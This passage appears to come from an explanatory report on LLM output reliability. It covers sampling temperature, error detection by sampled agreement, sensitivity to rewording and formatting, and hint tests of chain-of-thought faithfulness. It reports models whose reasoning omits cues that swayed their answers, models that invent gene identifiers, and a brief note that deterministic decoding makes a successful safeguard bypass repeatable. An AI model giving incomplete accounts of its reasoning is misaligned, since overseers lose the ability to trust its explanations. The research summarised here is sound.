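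Some models are very sensitive to sampling temperature. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly converted nested expressions to text and back 35.7% of the time at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Its success rate fell most on the most deeply nested expressions. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. As temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points, while the other seven lost at most 10.

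For other models, temperature hardly affects quality. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested models on writing code for 3D objects, and for both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, quality was indistinguishable across temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature zero did, however, make the Flash models write much longer reasoning before they answered. A team that wants the most accurate setting has to test different temperatures on its own model and task.

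### Ten identical runs on a gene table

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) measured both repeatability and correctness. The models had to pick genes from a table that compared gene activity in lung tumors with activity in the lymph nodes that drain them. For each gene, the table gave an effect size (how much the activity differed) and an adjusted p-value (smaller when the evidence for a real difference is stronger). These numbers came from DESeq2, a standard statistics program, and filtering or sorting the genes by adjusted p-value gave a reference answer for each task.

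Riasat gave the same table to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero and ran each prompt ten times. Agreement between two gene lists is the number of genes on both divided by the number on either, so 1.00 means the lists are identical and 0.00 means they share no genes.

| Task | What the score compares | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List genes with an adjusted p-value up to 0.05 | Model and reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
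| List genes between 0.05 and 0.10 | Model and reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the top 20 of 127 borderline genes | Model and reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pick the top 20 of 127 borderline genes | Repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick the top 20 under two wordings | The two wordings | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Rank genes from the table | Invented identifiers per run (a count) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

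In the top-20 task, each model returned the same genes on all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's shared five genes with it, and Claude's shared none. A buyer who tested only repeatability would have rated the three models equal.

The invented identifiers are the clearest errors. In a separate ranking task, Claude listed 20 identifiers per run that looked like gene names but were not in the table, and it kept doing so on repeated runs. Catching these errors takes no knowledge of biology, because a short program can check each name against the table.

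Some of the other low scores are harder to interpret. The top-20 prompt required using both effect size and adjusted p-value, but the reference ranks genes by adjusted p-value alone. A model that followed the prompt could score badly, so GPT-5.2's 0.14 does not prove it made a mistake. Riasat treats the reference as a consistent baseline and does not claim it is the biological truth.

The correct answer to the strictest task was an empty list, because no gene in the table had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less. Claude scored zero, which means it listed genes anyway, although Riasat describes the result as a failure to recover genes. In the next band, 35 genes qualified. Gemini scored 0.28, the same score it would have received for listing all 127 genes with values up to 0.15 (35/127 ≈ 0.28). That would mean it simply failed to apply the upper limit.

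The comparison of two wordings is weaker evidence because the prompts also differed in emphasis, as Riasat acknowledges. One specified a balance of effect size and statistical evidence, and the other specified ranking mainly by effect size. When the wording changed, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Gemini kept three and Claude kept all 20. A careful analyst would change the list too, so Gemini may have followed the changed instruction and Claude may have ignored it. A better test of harmless rewording would use prompts with the same meaning.

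The study covers one dataset and one kind of analysis, so its scores cannot rank these models in general. But it shows that current models can repeat a plain error ten times in a row at temperature zero.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Because disagreement between samples is a useful warning, researchers have built error detectors on it. One widely used measure is semantic entropy. The detector samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, it then calculates

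*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*. With logarithms to base 2, ten answers that all mean the same score 0, a nine-to-one split scores 0.47 and a seven-to-three split 0.88. "Yes, you're within the 30 days" and "Your refund is approved" would normally land in one group, so a mere change of words does not set off the alarm. A deterministic model scores 0 on every question, right or wrong.

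Kalai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judge whether the two answers were consistent. If a model judged its answers inconsistent, the system declined to answer. With this method, all four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

In the 100 refund cases, two sampled answers agree and are right in 66.6 cases on average, agree and are wrong in 10.6, and differ in the remaining 22.8. Compared with a single sampled answer, errors fall by about half, from 22 to 10.6, but the shop also loses 11.4 right answers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong refund decision costs compared with passing a case to a person. With a fixed answer, the shop can't make this trade-off, because the two answers always match and the system never passes a case to a person.

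### Errors that survive resampling

Some errors recur however many times a model is sampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their number of self-consistent errors was about the same as in smaller models or slightly higher.

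Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models. A score of 1 means that a detector rates every wrong answer as more suspicious than every right one, and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A poor result was almost inevitable because self-consistent errors, by definition, have no variation to detect. The score can fall below chance because right answers sometimes vary. Still, the result matters to anyone who treats agreement between answers as evidence that they are correct.

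A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answer into another and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal numbers. Adding this evidence raised the score of a classifier trained on trivia from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions. Customers who rent a model usually cannot see its internal numbers, but they can run a separate open model as the checker or compare two models' answers. The two models' errors may not be independent, because other studies have found that leading models often make the same mistakes.

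Asking a model to check its own work is risky. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a stated property and then, in a separate request, to judge whether the result had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam.

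This kind of consistency differs from giving the same answer on a rerun. The link is only a correlation across ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig also could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, and a model that approves whatever it has written would look very consistent. A model's approval of its own answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

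Later work has found further limits to detection by sampling. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that the answers of models trained to follow instructions may vary little even when the models are uncertain. Long answers pose another problem. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in answers from four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims. Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model continues from a false claim as it would from any other premise, and its uncertainty fades within a few words. The title refers to how quickly accuracy declines over the course of an answer, and the larger models generally made a higher share of supported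 claims.

Newer hallucination detectors combine differences in meaning with token probabilities. According to *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), hallucinations that a model produces consistently and with high confidence are still hard to detect.

### The case against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS*, by Joshi and colleagues, goes furthest in defending variation. It argues that deterministic inference hides both what a model can do and how it can fail, and should not be the normal way to test or run a model.

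The first experiment on hidden ability compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over 16 sampled answers in classifying sentiment and sarcasm in reviews and Reddit comments. For most of the open models tested, voting was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate. The gains were largest when the samples were moderately divided, and many came from cases like the kettle example, where most samples are right but the greedy path starts badly. Voting made little difference when nearly all the samples agreed or when they were spread evenly over the options. In a second experiment, the models had to write summaries that met requirements for content, length and style. Choosing among eight samples raised the success rate from 49% to 68% for Mixtral-8×22B, but only from 30% to 35% for the much smaller Phi-2.

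Deterministic testing can hide rare dangerous replies. If a harmful reply has a 1% chance on some prompt, a greedy test will normally miss it, while 300 sampled runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. A product that also uses greedy decoding would never give that reply to the exact prompt tested, but a customer's different wording could make the harmful reply the most probable one. Determinism also helps an attacker, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards once will do so every time.

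The paper's argument about failure is stronger than its measurements of ability. Voting over 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as one greedy answer, so some of the gain comes from the extra computation. The models are old, and a strong one may have little to gain. LLaMA-3 70B improved by at most about 5 points on sentiment, although by about 10 on sarcasm. On one sentiment task with reworded inputs, Vicuna-7B held up better with greedy decoding. The paper also labels one of its accuracy charts a placeholder, so the curves in that chart should not count as evidence.

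These experiments test greedy decoding, which is only one way to make outputs deterministic. A program could also draw 16 samples with fixed seeds on a batch-invariant server and return the majority answer. It would give the same answer every time and keep the full benefit of majority voting.

Another reply, a practical one, is to sample during testing and make the output deterministic in service. Joshi and colleagues leave room for this, since they call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what used to work. The shop could run each test case ten times at temperature 1. The kettle request would probably produce both approvals and denials, and the engineers could then rewrite the prompt or send claims with two dates to a person. They would also have to test the exact settings they plan to use in service, because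 the greedy answer can differ from the answer in most samples.

Advance testing covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and the shop has no record of how samples would split on a new customer's request. Where a wrong decision is expensive, the shop could also draw several samples for each live request, record the seeds, return the majority answer and refer close votes to staff. Customers would still get a repeatable answer, but it would take several times as much computing. Neither advance testing nor voting would catch an error that every sample shares. To find those errors, the shop has to compare the assistant's decisions with correct answers that someone has worked out from the policy and the order records.

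## Why rewording a prompt can change a repeatable answer

Determinism fixes a model's output only for an exact string of characters. If a customer adds a comma or misspells "kettle", the model gets a different input, and determinism doesn't guarantee the same answer. Customers rarely type the same message twice. If a refund request has five parts and customers phrase each part in one of ten ways, there are 100,000 possible messages. Most requests that reach a deterministic assistant are therefore new inputs, and the shop's engineers reran only one of the possible messages.

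### How a small edit changes the probabilities

A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using the lists for earlier tokens. The resulting list for the last token, called the hidden state, determines the probabilities for the next token. "My kettle came on March 3" and "The kettle arrived on March 3" contain different tokens, so the model starts with different numbers. The answers will match reliably only if the layers turn those numbers into similar hidden states.

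Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the layers tend to do the opposite. In an image classifier that they trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In the language model Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70, in the model's own units, in the late ones. They connect this distance to the output with an approximate inequality:

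|Δ log *p*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖

Here Δ log *p* is the change in the log of a token's probability, Δ*h* is the difference between the two hidden states, and *g* measures how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in the state. In the refund example, "denied" has a probability of 0.6 and "approved" 0.3. If rewording the prompt lowers the log probability of "denied" by 0.35 and raises that of "approved" by 0.35, "approved" moves ahead, at about 0.43 to 0.42. Unlike a typical rounding error, a rewording can reverse a lead this large.

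The inequality gives only an upper bound on how much the probabilities can differ, so a large bound doesn't show that they do. The approximation behind it also works best when the two states are close together, and these are not. Better evidence comes from a direct experiment in which Liu and Chu forced the two states to match at a chosen layer, and the models became consistently less sensitive to wording.

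Readers can't reliably judge an edit's effect by how small it looks. In Liu and Chu's tests on one set of instructions, typing errors changed the hidden state more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and synonyms changed it least. A misspelling can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Liu and Chu tested eleven models, none with more than 4 billion weights, so their measurements may not apply to the much larger commercial models.

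### What rewording does to test scores

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured how often rewording a problem changes whether a model gets it right. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model wrote rewordings of each problem, and another discarded any that changed the answer, leaving about 20 per problem. Eight models with downloadable weights then answered every version once at temperature zero. A separate model marked the answers, accepting "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same.

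One GSM8K problem asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick and the second 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the total is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. Phi-4 answered correctly, both on the original and on rewordings that opened with a polite request, called the second book "the next book", or placed the shelf in an artist's studio. When a rewording broke the task into several smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

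Thakur and colleagues call such changes drift. Negative drift is the share of problems that the model answers correctly in the original wording but gets wrong in at least one rewording. Positive drift is the share that it gets wrong in the original wording but right in at least one rewording. Subtracting negative drift from the reported score gives the worst-case score, the share of problems that the model gets right in every wording. Adding positive drift to the reported score gives the best-case score, the share that it gets right in at least one wording. On GSM8K, Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4%, negative drift of 55.2 points and positive drift of 5.8 points, so its worst-case score was 38.2% and its best-case score was 99.2%.

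The table gives the worst-case, reported and best-case scores, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 / 94.8 / 99.0 | 23.4 / 81.2 / 97.0 | 16.2 / 61.8 / 93.6 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 / 93.4 / 99.2 | 21.4 / 80.6 / 95.6 | 15.2 / 58.8 / 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 / 87.6 / 98.2 | 15.2 / 68.0 / 94.8 | 7.8 / 49.4 / 82.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2 / 86.2 / 98.2 | 13.6 / 64.4 / 95.0 | 3.4 / 43.8 / 85.8 |
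| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 / 82.6 / 97.4 | 16.4 / 62.2 / 92.6 | 0.8 / 26.0 / 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 / 48.0 / 88.8 | 21.0 / 72.0 / 95.4 | 2.4 / 38.0 / 75.8 |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4 / 48.0 / 88.6 | 5.8 / 46.4 / 89.6 | 0.0 / 19.4 / 66.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 / 48.4 / 91.2 | 14.2 / 54.8 / 92.4 | 0.0 / 9.0 / 46.6 |

The worst-case score is very demanding because a model must answer every rewording of a problem correctly. Suppose a model has an independent 3% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings. It would answer 97% of individual messages correctly but pass all 20 rewordings on only about 54% of problems (0.97²⁰). By the same calculation, a 4.4% failure rate per rewording would be enough to lower Phi-4's score from 93.4% to 38.2%. The true rate is probably higher, because real failures cluster on certain problems. Even so, a customer who sends one message can expect accuracy much closer to the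 average over wordings than to the worst case.

The best-case score is just as generous. An MMLU question has four options, so someone who guessed at random on the question and 20 rewordings of it would be right at least once 99.8% of the time. Much of the positive drift on a multiple-choice test could therefore be luck, though Thakur and colleagues interpret it as a capability that the original wording hid.

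They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, since strong models lose far more points than they gain. That imbalance is partly arithmetic, because a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points. But GPT-OSS-20B kept 40% of its correct GSM8K answers under every rewording, while Mistral-7B kept only 6%, so by that measure the stronger model is more robust.

Over all the models and tests, splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding spaces made 11.7% wrong. The most harmful rewordings were largely the same across models. Negative drift was less common when a model was more confident in its original answer, but it still affected 18.5% of the most confident answers, compared with 38.1% of the least confident. Testing a single rewording exposed only 30% of the problems that drifted at all, while testing five exposed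 74% and testing ten exposed 93%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The largest of the eight models has only 34 billion weights, and no person checked the rewordings or the marking. The list of changes includes removing content and adding ambiguity, which can easily alter a problem. The paper prints only fragments of the reworded bookshelf problem that Phi-4 failed, and these are all questions that contain no measurements. If the full version also left out the thicknesses, Phi-4's reply was correct.

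When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and mark the versions, average negative drift fell from 45.9 points to as little as 34.0. They call this shift within their margins of error, but those margins are no wider than 4.4 points. The ranking of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimated size of the effect.

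### Separating wording from ordinary variation

Thakur and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the drift they found may come from rounding on the server. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) checked for this by running the same prompt twice as well as rewording it. They tested 25 models as judges that graded or compared texts. One prompt asked whether a statement was "factually correct", and its reworded version asked whether the same statement was "accurate". This is a cleaner test than the gene-table prompts, which differed in emphasis.

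The clearest result came from Llama-3-8B, which rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It repeated every rating when the prompt was identical, but gave the same rating to only 66.8% of the summaries when the instruction changed.

Larger, newer models do better, but rewording still changes some of their answers. Claude Opus 4.7's coherence ratings matched 91.6% of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 73.6% when the wording changed. For yes-or-no questions about facts, agreement fell only from 99.0% to 96.0%. Across the judges whose repeatability was high enough for a fair comparison, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on facts and 3 to 5 on choices between two texts.

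A five-point scale leaves more room for small disagreements, since a move from 3 to 4 counts as a change. But coherence still showed the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the scale to two categories. They did not have an independent person or model confirm that the instructions in each pair had the same meaning, so some of the loss may reflect real differences between them.

A noisy model can look insensitive to wording in this kind of test. One DeepSeek judge repeated its coherence rating on 63.0% of the identical prompts and 62.8% of the reworded ones. Rewording appeared to have almost no effect because the judge's ratings already varied so much when the prompt stayed the same. Testers who compare models on robustness to rewording therefore also need to know how often each model repeats its answer to an identical prompt.

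### Typing errors and separators

Customers also make typing mistakes, which may matter more than their choice of words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests and measured how much accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each type. Typos, spacing errors and similar changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5.

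Most of the open models also lost less than one point to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues point out that another language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have tidied the language and made the questions easier. Messages from real customers aren't rewritten first. Newer models still have the problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points.

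Formatting can have an even larger effect. Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt before the question, with a separator character between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 16 to 29 points for four open models. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four, had the smallest gap, but on another test it was more sensitive than the 8-billion-weight version. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice.

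The best-known figure in this field comes from a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found differences of up to 76 points from formatting alone, as cited by Su and colleagues. The models it tested are now long out of date, so the figure should not serve as an estimate for a current product.

Developers control the separator but not the customer's wording, and the separator they choose applies to every request. They can test several and keep a good one, but they need to retest the product whenever somebody edits the template, even if the edit looks cosmetic.

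### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have blamed models for problems caused by crude scoring. Some scoring programs compare the probabilities a model gives to each answer label rather than checking the answer it writes. Others search the written answer for an exact string, so they mark a correct reply in an unexpected format as wrong. Rewording the prompt can change the format of the reply, and therefore the score, even when the answer is still correct.

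One study ran seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding, then scored the results with both an older method and a language model that judged whether each answer was right. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The models' ranking also became much more stable. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, the older method was about as steady as the model judge.

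This is strong evidence that the most dramatic formatting figures overstate the problem, but the problem remains. In Hua and colleagues' own check by human markers, the answers to 27% of the questions were right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%.

Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign that templates hardly matter, while Thakur and colleagues present similar behavior as severe fragility. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If each of 11 alternative templates had an independent 3% chance of changing the outcome, all 12 templates would agree on about 72% of questions. The model could look stable when judged by the 3% chance that a given template changes the outcome, but unstable when judged by the 28% of questions on which at least one template does.

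Average accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. If a rewording makes a model fail ten questions it used to get right and pass ten it used to fail, the average stays the same, even though users who ask the first ten questions now get wrong answers.

The scoring objection applies to some studies more than others. Thakur and colleagues already used a model to mark the answers, and they reworded the problems, whereas Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format around them. In *JudgeSense*, the allowed answers were so few and short that missed synonyms could hardly explain the changes. In a working product, a format error can also be a real failure. If the shop's payment software acts only on the word "approved", a correct reply of "Yes, you'll get your money back" still leaves the customer without a refund.

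In some tests, however, rewording changed little. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined models' answers about what they would attend to first in a given situation. Another model rewrote the prompts, and two more checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. On 262 matched pairs, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. The paper limits this conclusion to the rewrites it tested. Similar results should be read just as narrowly, since sensitivity depends on the model, the task and the kind of change.

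### Remedies and what they cost

Training a model on many phrasings of each task doesn't necessarily make its answers more consistent. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compared several such methods on four models with up to 8 billion weights. Simply mixing the phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual examples. Su and colleagues got similarly disappointing results when they trained a model on randomly varied separators.

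Sadrieh traced part of the difficulty to how training adjusts the weights. Each phrasing produces a small proposed change to every weight. For 57% of the weights in one model, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions, so averaging them canceled out some of the learning. One of Sadrieh's methods discards the smallest changes, finds the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

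This method roughly halved the variation on individual examples in the two small models whose weights Sadrieh trained in full, though one of them lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-weight models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. The method also needs memory to store a separate set of changes for each phrasing. Greater consistency did not always mean better answers, and on one example the trained model was wrong for every wording. A business that rents a model through an API usually can't use this method.

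Developers can search for the wording that works best on their own test cases and use it for every request. The search takes time, and they have to repeat it when the task or model changes. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst wordings depended on the particular example, so no single template is best for every example. A small addition to the prompt sometimes helps. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, average accuracy on one test of common sense rose by 1.5 to 27.9 points, depending on the model.

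The shop can normalize requests before they reach the model. A program could correct spelling, remove stray spaces and put the order number and reason for the return into a fixed template. It could then look up the delivery date and leave out the order date, which seems to have confused the assistant. Every wording of the kettle request would then produce the same prompt, and determinism would be useful because every customer making that request would get the same answer.

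Putting a customer's message into a fixed template can lose information. A customer who writes that the kettle arrived broken may have a right to a refund after 30 days, but a template without a field for defects would leave out the damage. If a language model fills in the template, it can also misread an unusual message, so wording can still affect the answer. A web form with a menu of reasons avoids that risk but is much less convenient than a chat assistant.

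Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers might make it less sensitive to wording, but the results are mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 still lost 2.38 points of accuracy to typos and similar changes when it used a chain of thought, compared with 2.79 points without one. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score robots' performance, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to keyboard errors in thinking mode than in its standard mode. Reasoning also adds time and expense to every request.

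**Voting over rewordings.** The system can write several versions of a request, answer each one and return the most common answer. This resembles voting over repeated samples, but *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) explains an important difference. For a numerical output, the expected squared error of an average over *K* versions is

(average bias)² + *V*/*K*

where *V* is the random variance of a single output and bias is the steady error that a particular wording causes. Repeated samples of one prompt all share the same bias, so taking more of them can only reduce the total. Each rewording brings its own bias. If the original wording is off by 1 unit and three rewordings are each off by 3 in the same direction, their average is off by 2.5, worse than the original alone. In the paper's experiments with robot control, the biases did not cancel out, and running four phrasings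 together cost 2.98 times as much as running one.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that having a model judge vote across prompts costs two to five times as much as using a single prompt. The default prompt produced the most common verdict in only 44.0% of cases, so voting would have changed many decisions, though not necessarily for the better. A small classifier that predicted which cases needed a vote cut the number of model calls by about 60% and preserved 86% of the full vote's decisions.

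Voting doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because two customers' messages may lead to different sets of rewordings. It may be most dependable as a warning, since it can reveal when even a deterministic model gives conflicting answers to five versions of a message. If the shop had tested rewordings of the kettle request, it could have seen both a denial and an approval before the customer had to ask twice.

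## Whether a logged chain of thought shows the model's actual reasons

A shop whose assistant both denies and approves a refund for the same kettle will want to know why. If the assistant writes a chain of thought, the engineers can read it in the log. For the denied request, they might find "Ordered February 27. Today is March 31. That is 32 days, so the return window has closed." The subtraction is right and the text leads smoothly to the denial, but it doesn't explain why the model counted from the order date.

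An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness takes an experiment because it depends on how the text relates to the computation that produced the answer.

Many researchers skip that step. An Oxford paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought in their models or data also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

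### What a business can log

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence by how close it is to the model's computation. The model's internal numbers are closest, followed by the full reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and finally the explanation shown to the user. Information can be lost at every step. A summary may drop a hesitation or a correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper does not measure how much providers' summaries lose.

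A company that runs a model with downloadable weights can log the full reasoning text, but customers of the big commercial providers mostly can't. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, which uses GPT-5.5 as its main example, OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary only if they request one. They can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer would be unable to read 86% of the output they paid for.

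The guide also prints a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary contains a remark that the fact is well known, followed by a discussion of how brief and charming the reply should be. An auditor would learn something about the answer's tone from this, but not how the model arrived at "Paris".

Anthropic says the reasoning text it returns is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". Many of its models omit even the summary by default. Anthropic's *migration guide* gives this as the default for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and notes that customers still pay for the reasoning. Unless a company changes the setting, its log will have an empty reasoning field for every decision.

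*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI console displays a model's full thinking, while the API returns only a cryptographically signed code. Buyers should check this with Google, because the paper also says one Anthropic setting returns the raw chain of thought, which Anthropic's documentation contradicts.

If a company has neither the model's reasoning nor a summary of it, its log contains only the reasons the model gave in its answer, such as "your order is 32 days old".

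### Planting a cue

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so they plant one and see whether the reasoning text mentions it. The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to C.
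4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the professor.

If the answer changes on 40 of 100 questions and the reasoning mentions the cue in 30 of those 40, the rate is 75%. The other 60 questions don't count because the cue had no visible influence to disclose.

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

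Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning text by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which tested whether their results hold for other models, reports that they found a model with 13 billion weights depended on its reasoning more than the other models, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion weights.

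A chain of thought can pass Lanham's test and fail Turpin's. Suppose the engineers replace "Ordered February 27" with "Delivered March 3" in the assistant's reasoning, and the model then approves the refund. This shows that the text affects the decision, but it doesn't show why the model originally wrote "Ordered".

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites their 2025 finding that the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was also longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

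Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that, when asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately, sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Someone who read only one of the arguments would have no reason to doubt it.

### Twelve models at temperature zero

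Young ran the largest of these hint tests in February and March 2026, on twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, on general knowledge and on graduate-level science, once without a cue and once with each of six cues:

- a professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen the option before
- false metadata containing an answer key
- a note about what an automated grader expects
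- an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission
- a reordering that put the target option first

That came to 41,832 runs. The five cues that added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that included them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the cue as a reason for the answer, and found that it did in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models. In the two families where Young tested an older and a newer model, DeepSeek and Qwen, the newer one had the higher rate.

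The reasoning was least likely to mention social pressure. The rate was 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier choice and 53.9% for the professor, compared with 79.4% for the answer taken without permission. This is a problem for a customer-service product because customers can easily apply such pressure by writing "your colleague already promised me a refund".

In some cases where the model didn't mention the cue, the cue may not have influenced its answer. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so a change that happened by chance could look like the cue's effect. Reordering the options without adding any text moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If all of those changes were due to chance, and chance affected every cue equally, chance would explain about 9% of the 10,276 cases but 29% of those with the supposed earlier choice. The mention rate for that cue is therefore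 probably too low.

All the runs used temperature zero and a fixed seed, which a buyer who wants deterministic output would ask for, but these settings did not make the explanations faithful. (Young used a hosted service, where they can't guarantee identical text.) Full determinism would not have helped either, because an exact rerun reproduces the same explanation, including its omissions. If the shop had logged the reasoning behind its hundred identical denials, it would have a hundred copies of one explanation, which are no better evidence for that explanation than a single copy.

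### Reasoning text and answer text

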